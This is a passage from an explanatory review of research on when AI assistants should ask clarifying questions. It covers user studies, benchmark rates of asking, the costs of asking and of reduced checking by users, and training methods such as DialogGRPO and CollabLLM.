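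Even six to ten questions are probably too many for everyday use. The researchers paid these participants, each question took about seven seconds, and the pictures showed whether the search was getting closer. A chatbot that asks ten questions before recommending a laptop shows the user nothing until the end.

The wrong answers are more surprising. In the first version, 98 percent of participants said the questions were easy, and they had only just read the description, yet about one answer in six contradicted it. Such mistakes add up over a long series of questions. If each answer has a 12.2 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mistake in 14 answers is

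1 − 0.878<sup>14</sup> ≈ 0.84

For two answers it is 0.23. The real mistakes weren't independent, since a few questions got almost only wrong answers. A system could therefore avoid many mistakes by dropping its most confusing questions. People shopping for themselves have no description to contradict, but they can still give an answer they later disagree with.

### What searchers click on, and what they find useful

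Microsoft's search engine, Bing, has shown clarifying questions to people doing their own searches. The question appeared above the results of some searches, with two to five answers to click on. In *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020) studied 74.6 million occasions when Bing showed one. They report clicks only relative to the average, so readers can't tell how many people ignored the questions.

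*Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out that web searchers can skip a clarifying question and go straight to the results. A chatbot that asks a question instead of answering doesn't give users that option, so a question that searchers would simply ignore could annoy people in a chat.

People clicked on an answer 1.58 times as often as average when they typed their search as a full question, and 0.96 times as often when they didn't. They also clicked more after longer searches. This is encouraging for chatbots, because people often write to them in sentences.

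Clarifying questions drew 1.52 times the average number of clicks when a search had one meaning but left open which aspect the person wanted, much like a request with a missing detail. When the search's wording was ambiguous, they drew 0.70 times the average. Zamani and colleagues suggest this is because one meaning of an ambiguous search is usually far more common than the rest, and that the top results already cover it.

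A question can be useful even if most people give the same answer. When Bing asked "What version of Windows are you looking for?", people chose Windows 10 more than ten times as often as any other version. Zamani and colleagues think these people had assumed Windows 10 and didn't notice they had left it out until they saw the question. The curse of knowledge would produce this kind of omission.

Sessions in which people used the clarifying questions showed 16.6 percent less dissatisfaction than Bing searches overall. The researchers inferred dissatisfaction from behavior, such as leaving a result almost at once or rewording the search within a few minutes. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because Bing showed no question for many searches. People who click on a suggested answer may also differ from those who don't.

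A click on a clarifying question doesn't prove that the question helped. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (Rahmani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used two collections of Bing questions with about 1,600 human ratings of usefulness in total. Raters gave the top mark to 94 percent of questions of the form "What would you like to know about X?" in one collection and 75 percent in the other. Yet Bing's users clicked on that wording relatively little, and much more on "Who are you shopping for?", which got the top mark only 57 percent of the time.

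Both papers advise designers to ask specific questions, but they disagree about what counts as specific. Zamani and colleagues call "What would you like to know about X?" general, because Bing could ask it after any search. Rahmani and colleagues count it among the more useful, detailed questions, because it asks which part of the subject the person wants. The findings on search length also differ. As searches got longer, clicks rose but rated usefulness fell. Some of these differences may be noise. "What are you trying to do?" never got the top mark in one collection and always got it in the other, which suggests that raters saw very few examples.

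The papers do agree that questions with only two suggested answers did slightly worse than those with three to five. This is probably because two options often leave out what the person wants. Both also found that questions worked better for searches with an open aspect than for ambiguous ones, although the difference was small in one of Rahmani and colleagues' collections.

### Good questions, poor questions and no questions

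Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) found in *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* that good questions improved both search performance and satisfaction. Middling and poor ones made things worse than asking nothing, so an assistant that asks whenever it is unsure can do harm.

A second experiment covered whole search sessions. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Asking Clarifying Questions*, gave 89 people search tasks such as gathering information about Bellevue, a city in Washington State. A good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with five places to choose from. A middling one asked whether the person needed information about Bellevue in Nebraska. A poor one asked what they would like to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York. Some participants saw no questions, some saw one with every search, and others saw one only when it was of a particular quality.

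| Questions shown in the session | Satisfaction (1–5) | Found it helpful | Relevant results found | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 25% | 1.86 | 67 |
| Poor ones only | 3.00 | 22% | 2.17 | 69 |
| Middling ones only | 3.63 | 50% | 1.58 | 56 |
| Good ones only | 3.65 | 72% | 2.96 | 90 |
| One with every search, including good ones | 3.32 | 62% | 2.47 | 109 |

People who saw only good questions found about 20 percent more relevant results per second than people who saw none. When the system asked a question with every search, people found about 17 percent fewer per second, even though some of the questions were good. After a poor question, people also looked less closely at later results, even if the next question was good.

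These figures are rough because the study used only four tasks, some of the groups were small, and the paper doesn't mark any of the differences in satisfaction as statistically significant. People who saw only middling questions were almost as satisfied as those who saw only good ones, although they found the fewest relevant results, so satisfaction was a poor measure of search success. The researchers also wrote and graded the questions beforehand, whereas a working assistant has to judge its own question before asking it.

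### Answering a language model's questions

A search engine has to choose its clarifying questions from a few standard wordings, while a language model can ask about anything and adapt to the previous answer. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested this more flexible questioning with 388 people, recruited mostly through a website for paid studies. The tasks were about preferences the model couldn't look up: which online articles a person would like to read, when (if ever) it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what kinds of email address a website should accept.

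Some participants wrote a short paragraph describing their preferences. Others spent five minutes with GPT-4, answering open questions, answering yes-or-no questions, or judging examples it made up. GPT-4 then used the paragraph or the conversation to predict how the same person would judge new cases. If it gave "yes" a probability of 80 percent, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no.

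Asking people questions led to better predictions than having them write a paragraph in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when the score also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs in every task. The groups had only 20 to 30 people each, and the advantages over other methods were statistically significant only in the tasks about articles and email addresses. Participants found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing, and they generally found yes-or-no questions and examples easier.

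In the email task, GPT-4 predicted people's preferences slightly less accurately with the paragraphs they had written than with no information about them. This could be noise, but some people had described their preferences wrongly. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". Asking this person for their rule would have produced the same wrong answer, whereas showing them an example revealed what they really thought. Examples may therefore be a better way to question people whose goals are still partly unformed.

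Clarifying questions can help only if people want different things. Li and colleagues measured how much participants disagreed about each test case and found an average entropy of 0.77 bits, which corresponds to a split of about 77 to 23. If everyone had given the same answer, GPT-4 could have guessed it without taking five minutes of their time. The researchers also found no sign that the questions had changed people's minds, since participants who had talked to GPT-4 judged the test cases much as the others did.

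Five minutes is a long time to spend on one request, but it makes more sense for preferences that an assistant will use many times, such as a person's taste in articles. The study also measured how well a model could predict people's judgments, rather than whether its answers helped them. In health research, which comes closer to measuring helpfulness, people with real symptoms got more accurate diagnoses from a chatbot that asked questions.

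### Two questions, then a faulty answer

All of these studies examine only the answer or the user's opinion of it. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looked at what people do next, specifically whether answering clarifying questions makes them less careful.

In one study, 180 people made everyday decisions with an AI assistant. Each participant worked through three of six scenarios: choosing earbuds for cycling, getting a smart lock installed, planning a trip to New York, renting a flat in Chicago, buying a car, and arranging a dinner for friends. About half used AI daily, and 143 said they always or often compared options and checked details themselves when they used it.

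Every scenario had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with an open preference. For example, the smart lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose whether to install it themselves or have someone else do it. The requirements stayed on the screen throughout. Participants sent a request that the researchers had written, which included all the requirements and left out only the preferences.

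The assistant answered half of the participants straight away. It first asked the other half about their preferences in two of the three parts, offering two options for each. Each answer had one paragraph per part, which followed the participant's stated preference or, where the assistant hadn't asked, one of the two options at random. Both groups waited about ten seconds while the assistant appeared to search, then got answers of about 200 words.

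The researchers prepared every paragraph in advance to control the mistakes. Each participant got one correct answer and two that each broke one requirement. In the smart lock scenario, someone who chose to install the lock themselves might get a suitable recommendation, except that the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could catch every mistake by comparing the answer with the requirements on the screen. They then either accepted the answer or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote what they would ask the assistant.

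| | No questions | Two questions | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the answer | 80.7 s | 55.0 s | .003 |
| Time spent deciding what to change | 81.0 s | 60.4 s | .024 |
| Accepted the answer unchanged: all answers | 46% | 60% | .024 |
| Accepted the answer unchanged: correct answers | 61% | 76% | .039 |
| Accepted the answer unchanged: faulty answers | 39% | 52% | .034 |
| Named the mistake in a request for changes | 38% | 30% | .14 |
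| Confidence in using the answer (0–100) | 61.1 | 68.1 | .032 |
| Felt the assistant understood what mattered (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | .020 |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | .043 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | .009 |

(The *p* value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the questions had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if it is below .05.)

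These are small to medium effects. Cohen's *d* divides a difference by how much individuals typically vary, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. It was 0.54 for reading time, 0.42 for deciding time and 0.38 for accepting answers unchanged. People read less even when the answer was correct, so dealing with mistakes doesn't fully explain the other group's extra time.

Participants rated the questions' usefulness at about 8 out of 10, and only 17 percent agreed that answering them took extra effort. These results would count as a success by the usual measures of user experience. *Ask Before or After?* (2026), which Zheng and colleagues cite, also found that clarifying questions could increase trust and confidence, though they could require more mental effort.

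### Where people missed the mistakes

The assistant had asked about two of the three parts of each decision, so the researchers could compare its mistakes in those parts with its mistakes in the third. In the parts it had asked about, the mistake was always in the firm requirement, never in what the person had just told it.

| Response to a faulty answer | No questions at all | Mistake in a part the assistant hadn't asked about | Mistake in a part it had asked about |
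|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole answer unchanged | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Left the faulty paragraph unchanged | 57% | 59% | 72% |
| Named the mistake | 38% | 37% | 23% |
| Said at the end that they had noticed it | 50% | 43% | 37% |

When the mistake was in a part the assistant hadn't asked about, people who had answered questions caught it about as often as people who hadn't. Most of the difference between the two groups came from mistakes in the parts it had asked about. Among people who answered questions, the mistake's location made a statistically significant difference in the first three rows but not in the fourth. The researchers rotated the mistakes so that each one appeared equally often in parts the assistant had asked about and parts it hadn't, so the ones people missed weren't simply harder to spot.

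The comparison between the two groups is weaker evidence of careless checking than it first appears. To accept an answer unchanged, a participant had to be content with all three paragraphs. When the assistant asked no questions, it picked the preferences at random, so some people requested changes unrelated to the mistake, and these requests counted as rejecting a faulty answer. Participants made such requests for 19 percent of all answers when the assistant asked no questions and 11 percent when it did. On measures that concern only the mistake, the groups differed in the expected direction, but the differences could be due to chance.

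Clarifying questions also left people about as able to tell good answers from bad ones. People accepted correct answers 22 points more often than faulty ones without questions, and 24 points more often with them. The questions made them more willing to accept any answer, which was partly reasonable because the answers suited them better.

Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between parts. The first is grounding. When the assistant asks how a person wants the lock fitted and then follows their choice, the person has evidence that it understood them, and may treat everything about installation as settled, including the deadline. The second is that people skim a paragraph that matches their preference because it looks right. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the assistant always used the answers it got. Testing either an assistant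 that asked and then ignored the answer, or one that matched people's preferences without asking, would distinguish between them.

Familiarity may explain some of the time saved, since people who had already thought about two parts of the decision could read the answer faster. It doesn't easily explain why they missed more mistakes in those parts.

Even when people later said they had noticed a mistake, they had left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24 percent of the time. When they had only suspected that something was wrong, they left it unchanged 90 percent of the time, almost as often as when they had noticed nothing (92 percent). People gave these answers at the end of the study, after the researchers had explained the mistakes, so some may have claimed to notice more than they did.

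Participants weren't going to live in the flat or use the earbuds, and people might check more carefully when their own money is at stake. They also hadn't written the requirements, and someone who has typed a one-week deadline may be more likely to remember it. In real use, though, the requirements are seldom listed next to the answer, which would make mistakes harder to catch. The researchers tested only broken requirements because an earlier trial with 21 people, where six spotted a broken requirement and only one spotted a factual error, suggested that factual errors were too hard to find. The assistant always asked exactly two questions, each with two options. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment.

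### When asking pays

Asking is worthwhile when the answer would change the result, the user can give it, the question is easy to answer, and a wrong guess would have serious consequences. Formal models of the decision use much the same factors. Dong and colleagues, for example, weigh the expected gain from asking against the mental effort of answering, as summarised in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026).

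In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) consider a question valuable only if the task needs the answer, the user can supply it, the conversation doesn't already contain it and the assistant can't look it up. In one of their examples, an agent needlessly asks a customer to confirm which order they mean when the customer has only one. Another agent usefully asks whether the customer will accept a particular replacement, which only the customer can decide.

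How often the answer to a clarifying question changes the result also depends on the user. An assistant that guesses will usually choose what most people want, so its guesses serve people with unusual preferences worst. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that asking can reduce this bias but makes more work for users. For instance, asking about diet before giving a recipe wastes a few seconds for most people but saves someone with a nut allergy from a useless answer.

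Whether the user can answer is easy to overlook, because people nearly always answer something. If an assistant takes every answer at face value, a question about a single detail improves the result only when

chance that the guess is wrong > chance that the user's answer is wrong

In the second version of the shopping study, 12 percent of answers were wrong, so an assistant that could guess a detail correctly nine times out of ten would do better not to ask. People presumably make fewer mistakes about their own budget than about a product description they have just read. They may make more mistakes about a preference they have never put into words, and in that case showing them an example or a rough draft is likely to get a more reliable answer than asking directly.

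The effort of answering depends on the wording as well as the number of questions. Zhang and colleagues estimate the cost of a conversation to the user as

cost = Σ [1 + (1 − *r*/20) + (1 − *v*/10)]

where *r* is how easy each question is to read, from 0 to 20, and *v* is how valuable it is, from 0 to 10. A language model assigns both scores. Suppose two questions are equally readable, with an *r* of 18. If one has a value of 9, it costs 1.2, while a question with a value of 1 costs 2.0. When people compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions, they agreed with the formula about which took more effort 75 percent of the time, leaving out ties. Chance would give 50 percent.

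The first few questions also seem to bring most of the benefit. Zhang and colleagues limited eight models to between one and three questions per customer-service task. The models kept 86 to 94 percent of the score they achieved with unlimited questions, while the burden on the user fell by 36 to 73 percent. The users were simulated and couldn't get annoyed, so the result shows how soon further questions stop yielding much useful information, but not how many questions real people would tolerate.

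The more harm a wrong guess would do, the more effort a clarifying question can be worth. A question that would be tiresome before the AI writes a birthday rhyme is a small burden before an agent pays for something or deletes a file.

But when errors are more serious, less careful checking is also more harmful. Suppose that in 10 out of 100 answers, the assistant breaks a firm requirement that it has asked about. If people behaved as in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, they would leave 72 percent of those mistakes in place instead of 57 percent, which is 1.5 more uncaught mistakes per 100 answers. In return, about 8 more answers would suit their preferences the first time. On these rough figures, asking is worth it unless an uncaught mistake is more than about five times as bad as having to request a change. Someone choosing a restaurant would probably accept that trade, but someone about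 to sign a lease might not if the mistake they miss is a deposit of two months' rent.

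## Why do assistants rarely ask, and can they be trained to ask well?

Most language models answer an underspecified request without asking anything. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* measures this with VagueBench, a set of complete user requests that the researchers shortened in two stages. First they weakened or deleted the words that named the task, such as "summarize", and kept all the details. For example, a request for a five-point summary of an article became "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications". Then they removed most of the details too, which typically left a phrase of five to ten tokens. On average, a request kept 77 percent of its original information after the first stage and 19 percent after the second.

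The researchers sent 250 requests in each form to seven models, with no instructions beyond "You are a helpful assistant". Another model classified each first reply as a question or an answer.

| Model | Asked when the task was vague | Asked when most details were gone too |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Four open models | 0.8–2.0% | 1.2–3.6% |

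Real users didn't write these shortened requests, and a model can often guess the task from the other details in a request. Someone who asks for five bullet points on an article's economic implications almost certainly wants a summary, so answering immediately is reasonable. Answering immediately is harder to defend when four fifths of the information is missing, but all seven models did so for at least 89 percent of those requests.

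The classifier counted a reply as an answer if it attempted the task and then ended with a question, for example by listing restaurants and then asking about other preferences. The table therefore shows only how often a model asked instead of answering. Chat products also give their models much longer instructions, which can change how often they ask, and all three companies now have newer models.

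### An agent that stops to ask

Some products ask more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In a blog post about the study, the software company Cosmic puts the rates on those most complex tasks at 16.4 percent of turns for clarification and 7.1 percent for interruptions.

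Anthropic also had Claude classify why the agent stopped. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35 percent of cases and to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13 percent. It also sometimes stopped for passwords or permission, and even a perfectly written request might not have prevented those stops.

Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, so training can evidently produce this behavior. But the company acknowledges that Claude may ask at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as a planning mode may affect the figures. Claude Code's users are also mostly doing software work, so they may have a clearer idea of what they want than someone planning a holiday, and a wrong guess can waste an hour of the agent's work.

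### Ratings that reward an immediate answer

The usual explanation for the low rates is how developers train chatbots. Once a model has learned to write, developers typically have raters, who may be people or other models, compare replies to the same message, then train the model to favor the kind they prefer. Herlihy and colleagues argue that because a rater usually judges a single reply, an answer looks more helpful than a question, which would help only in the next reply. They add that the rater didn't write the request and may not notice that an answer rests on a wrong guess.

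If someone asks, "Is my outfit appropriate for the event?", a model can say yes, which is quick to read but worthless. It can hedge with a long answer about dress codes, fabrics and colours. It can also ask what the person is wearing and what the dress code is. The person then has to write a short reply, but the model can give a useful answer. Herlihy and colleagues argue that ratings of single replies favour the first two responses. In their tests, GPT-4 mostly answered directly, even when a request left out nearly everything that mattered.

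*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the choice of rating can reverse the result. A simulated user asked for a program to split a text file into words. One model wrote a program that also put everything in lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for. Another model first asked about the user's preferences. When the researchers scored only the helpfulness of that single reply, the program scored higher because it looked more complete. When they also scored the next two or three turns, the question scored much higher.

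Evidence from actual training data supports the same conclusion. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) examined a widely used synthetic preference dataset and found questions in 13.8 percent of preferred replies and 18.4 percent of rejected ones. They counted every kind of question, so some would have clarified nothing.

Shaikh and colleagues then trained a small model on these preferences and had it write the supporter's side of emotional support conversations. They compared when the model and human supporters asked for clarification, asked a follow-up question or acknowledged what the person had said. The longer they trained the model, the less it matched the humans on all three. An earlier stage of training, on example conversations, had no such effect.

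However, the model asked for clarification in only 0.5 percent of replies before preference training and 0.9 percent after, compared with 3 percent for humans. The experiment therefore supports the claim that preference training worsened the model's timing better than the claim that it made clarifying questions rarer. In a separate set of models trained on human ratings, the three behaviors together did become less frequent, by 7 to 12 percent on average.

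If single-reply ratings are the problem, rating a later reply should help. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, tested this on short factual questions, many of them ambiguous. Simulated users answered each clarifying question, saw the resulting answer, and then judged whether the question had been worth asking. Ties between asking first and answering directly went to the direct answer, to avoid rewarding needless questions.

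The researchers scored how well models' answers matched what different users had meant, from 0 to 100. Llama 3, a small open model, scored 30.9 when trained to ask with ordinary ratings and 36.5 when trained with ratings of the answer that followed the question. Two other models gained about 4.5 points from the same change. These versions asked a question every time. Learning when to ask was evidently harder than learning to write a useful question. When the researchers trained Llama 3 to choose between asking and answering, its score fell to 29.1. A Llama 2 model given the same choice agreed with human labels of which original questions were ambiguous 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for random choices.

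### Noticing a gap and judging its size

Models can often detect that something is missing when asked directly. Huang and colleagues gave models logic puzzles with facts removed and asked how many more facts they needed. The models answered "none" only 0.6 percent of the time. But when two facts were missing, their answers were too low more than four times as often as they were too high.

The models also had trouble choosing what to ask. When two facts were missing, no model picked exactly the right pair in more than 40 percent of puzzles, and telling the models how many facts they needed helped only a little. When they could ask one question at a time, they often stopped too soon. If a bad first question was followed by a good one, 12 of 14 models ended up with enough information almost as often as when their first question was good.

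Ordinary requests don't come with a fixed list of possible questions, so the exact rates won't apply to them. But these results suggest that making a model more likely to ask would solve only part of the problem. The model also has to judge how much information it lacks and whether getting it is worth the user's time.

### When a question is worth its cost

M R and colleagues define the value of a question by comparing two expectations:

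value of a question = best result expected after hearing the answer − best result expected now

For one missing detail, this gives a simple rule. The assistant should ask if

chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess × chance that the question resolves it > cost of asking

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose an assistant has a 30 percent chance of guessing a detail wrongly, a wrong guess would cost the user five minutes, and a question would resolve the matter 90 percent of the time. Asking then saves an average of

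0.30 × 5 × 0.90 = 1.35 minutes

or 81 seconds. If reading and answering the question takes 20 seconds, it is well worth asking. With a 3 percent chance of a wrong guess, the saving is only about 8 seconds, and the assistant should just answer. The two options break even at a risk of about 7.4 percent.

An assistant can use the same rule to decide when to stop asking. If the user's first answer reduces the risk of an unsuitable result from 30 to 6 percent, an equally good second question would save 16 seconds on average but take 20. If a wrong guess would waste an hour, however, even a 3 percent risk justifies a question, because asking saves more than a minute and a half on average.

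The rule works only if the assistant's estimates are roughly right. A model that estimates the risk at 5 percent when it is really 30 percent will calculate a saving of 13.5 seconds and fail to ask when it should. Models that underestimate how much they are missing are likely to make this kind of error. Time also doesn't capture every drawback of asking, since clarifying questions can annoy people or make them check the answer less carefully.

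### Why a prompt isn't enough

The simplest way to make a model ask is to tell it to. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* tested this on Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, which was told it could ask a question whenever one seemed necessary. The paper compared this with several other methods, including its own training method, DialogGRPO.

| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Asked when the task was vague | Asked when most details were gone too | Asked when the request was complete |
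|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Prompted to ask if necessary | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| With a method that estimates uncertainty before replying | 58.8% | 62.4% | 56.4% |
| Trained on the best example conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| Trained with DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The prompt made the model ask more often but no better at telling when it needed to. It asked about complete requests slightly more often than about requests with a vague task. Its questions were also poor. When most details were missing, each recovered an average of 0.38 pieces of information, compared with 0.87 after DialogGRPO training.

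Shaikh and colleagues found a similar result with the older GPT-3.5. In emotional support conversations, a prompt raised the share of its replies containing follow-up questions from 11 to 42 percent, compared with 28 percent for human supporters. However, the model still rarely asked at the same points as the humans.

### How DialogGRPO rewards a question

DialogGRPO scores each question separately, so a good question gets credit even if the rest of the conversation goes badly.

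1. The researchers start with a shortened request and the complete one behind it. A strong language model that can see the hidden details proposes several questions, and a simulated user answers them.
2. They repeat this after each useful answer, which produces a map of possible conversations. If two conversations have uncovered the same details in a different order, they join at the same point on the map.
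3. Each question earns points for the new details it uncovers, up to a limit.
4. It also earns points for where it leads. The researchers sample conversations that continue from that point and average their final scores. A final score is higher if the answer covers what the user wanted without adding unsupported assumptions, and lower if the conversation took more questions.
5. They compare each question with the others at the same point on the map, and train the model to favour those that did better than average.

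Suppose a user types "recommend a laptop" and training compares three possible clarifying questions. The first is about budget and intended use, the second is about weight, and the third is about favourite colour, which the user doesn't have. In this invented example, each new detail the user gives earns 0.1 points, and that is added to the average score of the later conversation, which is 0.70 after the first question and 0.65 after the second. The first question therefore scores 0.90 and the second 0.75. The colour question yields no new detail, so it gets the average of the two later scores, 0.675, minus a 0.05 penalty for the wasted turn, for a total of 0.625. Only the question about budget and use scores above the three-question average of about 0.76, so training favours it.

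Both kinds of points matter. Without the points for later conversations, the model's final answers covered less of what the user wanted, because it chose questions that brought immediate gains but didn't help later. Without the points for immediate gains, it uncovered fewer details per question.

Most of the change in how often the model asked came from imitation rather than this scoring. A version that only imitated the best conversations on the map asked a question in response to 82 to 86 percent of the vague requests and 6.4 percent of the complete ones. Comparing questions with each other added about six points on vague requests.

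The improvement in the final answers also has more than one cause. The researchers scored how well each answer matched the complete request, from 0 to 1. DialogGRPO raised this score from 0.49 to 0.64 when the task was vague, and from 0.38 to 0.67 when most details were missing too. But it also raised the score from 0.58 to 0.74 for complete requests, where the model hardly ever asked questions, so the training must also have changed how the model writes its answers. That change alone could account for the whole gain on requests where only the task was vague. The gain on requests that also lacked most details is nearly twice as large, so the questions more likely contributed to it.

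The trained models asked much less often on other material. On ambiguous factual questions from another test, the trained Qwen model asked 16.3 percent of the time, up from 1.1 percent, and a Gemma model trained the same way reached 34.4 percent. Both improved substantially, but a model that asks for clarification on nine in ten of VagueBench's vague requests can still fail to ask about most ambiguous questions of a different kind.

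### Two tests with people

Wu and colleagues trained their model, CollabLLM, on conversations with a simulated user. They scored each reply by the conversations likely to follow it, based on how well the final result matched the goal, how much text the user had to read and write, and how engaging a language model rated the exchange. Looking two turns ahead gave most of the benefit with a reasonable amount of computation.

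They then had 201 paid participants write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: Llama 3.1 8B without further training, the same model prompted to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Participants first answered a few questions about their topic, to give them a rough idea of what they wanted to write, and then exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant.

CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time people spent by 10.4 percent compared with the untrained model. It was 15.6 percent faster than the prompted model, which often asked unnecessary questions. One participant complained that the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over". Another said CollabLLM had also asked for information they had already given. Because everyone had to exchange at least eight messages, the study can't show whether people in a hurry would have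 tolerated the questions.

On one test, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53 percent of ambiguous questions and 28 percent of clear ones, up from 16 and 10 percent before training. On VagueBench, the released version of CollabLLM asked about only 3 to 4 percent of vague requests, while DialogGRPO, using the same underlying model, asked about 77 to 82 percent. VagueBench's requests resemble those DialogGRPO trained on, whereas CollabLLM learned from documents, programs and maths problems. A high rate of asking on one test is therefore a poor guide to how well an assistant works with people.

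M R and colleagues studied what to ask when the user will answer only a few questions. They trained the small model from their photograph test, Qwen3-8B, to recover the missing details by questioning a simulated user. For each training request, they ran 32 conversations, rewarded each for the share of missing details in its final description, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. A detail the model could guess from the request would appear in most of the 32 descriptions, so including it gave a conversation little advantage.

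When the model could ask one question per missing detail, it recovered 27.7 percent of those details before training and 78.2 percent after. Training made no real difference when the model couldn't ask questions, so the gain came from asking better ones. When the trained model could decide for itself when to stop asking, it usually stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 points less.

The researchers also trained a version with impatient simulated users, who could stop answering at any moment, hoping the model would learn to ask its most valuable questions first. It didn't help. Even in tests with other impatient simulated users, this version recovered fewer of the missing details than the one trained with patient users (65.9 percent versus 69.1 percent).

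They then tested the version trained with patient users on 76 people. Each participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a similar image, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. Participants did this three times with the trained model and three times with the untrained one, in random order.

| Average per image | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
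| Time | 534 s | 440 s |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the description's similarity to the reference | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |

People got closer to the photograph with fewer questions and in less time. The gains in similarity were small, on a measure with a maximum of 1, but participants had already written a median of 74 words before the first question, so there was less left to ask about than after a typical short request. The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer and drew longer answers. M R and colleagues suggest that people stopped sooner because they felt they had said enough. Participants may also have found the long questions tiring, although the shorter total time is some evidence against this.

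The experiment is good evidence that training can improve which questions a model asks. But both models kept asking until the participant stopped them, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can identify when no question is needed.

### Users who always know what they want

All of these training methods rely on simulated users who are unusually helpful. In VagueBench, the simulated user has a list of hidden details with a reply ready for each. If the assistant asks about the budget, the user states it, and if one question touches on two details, the user supplies both. The user gives a reply such as "you decide for me" only when asked about something not on the list. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* acknowledges that its gains are probably an upper limit, because real people give partial answers, change the subject or refuse to elaborate.

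The shortened requests add to the problem because each was cut down from a complete one. In training, "Palo Alto Japanese food" always comes with an unstated budget, and the model is rewarded for finding it, but a real user who types those four words may have no budget in mind.

Simulated users exaggerate the chance that a question resolves the problem. In the earlier example with a 10 percent risk of a wrong guess, asking takes 20 seconds. It saves 27 seconds if 90 percent of users can settle the matter but only 15 if half can, so it is worthwhile only in the first case. A model that has practised only on users with every answer ready will tend to ask too much in cases like this.

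Simulated users can give away the answers to their own questions. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, each simulated user knew the correct answer to the factual question it asked. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply could still hint at it, which someone who sincerely wants to know the answer can't do. Such hints may partly explain why the best question-asking version of Llama 3 scored 42.9 on questions with only one reading, where there was nothing to clarify, compared with 31.2 for a version that answered directly.

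The tests with people are partly reassuring because skills that models learned from simulated users did carry over. But M R and colleagues' participants could look at the photograph whenever a question came up, so, like the simulated users, they nearly always had an answer. Wu and colleagues' test was closer to ordinary use because participants began with only a rough idea. One of them praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of". The training reward can't measure that benefit because, for writing tasks, it compared the final document with an article chosen in advance. A question that led the user to a different and better idea would have lowered the score.

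## What can a design do besides asking questions?

Suppose someone types only "Write me a cover letter for a museum job". The job is a part-time post in the museum's education department. The applicant taught in a primary school for nine years, then spent two years at home looking after their father. These are missing details, which the applicant knows but hasn't mentioned. The request is also ambiguous, because it could mean a letter for one advertised post or a general one to send to several museums. And the applicant hasn't decided whether to mention the two years at home, so that part of the goal is unformed.

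An assistant could ask about some of this. It could also use one of the designs below, or combine several.

| Design | What the applicant gets | What it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Stated assumptions | A full letter, with a note that it assumes an advertised post and no career break | A missing detail with one likely value |
| Several versions | One letter for an advertised post and one to send to any museum | Ambiguous wording, or a taste people can recognise but not describe |
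| Rough draft | An opening paragraph to react to | An unformed goal |
| Fuller prompt | A longer version of their own request, to edit or approve | Missing details that earlier messages hint at |
| Memory | A letter that already mentions the nine years of teaching | Missing details that rarely change |
| Choices or a form | Buttons for tone and length, and a box for the job advert | Missing details that nearly every cover letter needs |

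### Stating the assumptions

An assistant can guess what the user means and state its assumption so that the user can correct it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, recommends this for the question "What are some popular colleges in Rochester?" The model should list colleges in Rochester, New York, and invite the user to say if they meant a different Rochester. The spec treats asking which Rochester they mean before answering as a violation.

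Whether this works better than asking depends on how often people notice a wrong guess. Take the earlier invented figures: a 30 percent chance of a wrong guess that wastes five minutes, and a 20-second question that settles the matter nine times out of ten. Asking costs the user 29 seconds on average, 20 for the question and 9 for the remaining risk. Now suppose the assistant states its guess in a line that takes 3 seconds to read, a correction takes 30 seconds, and users notice a wrong guess with probability *n*:

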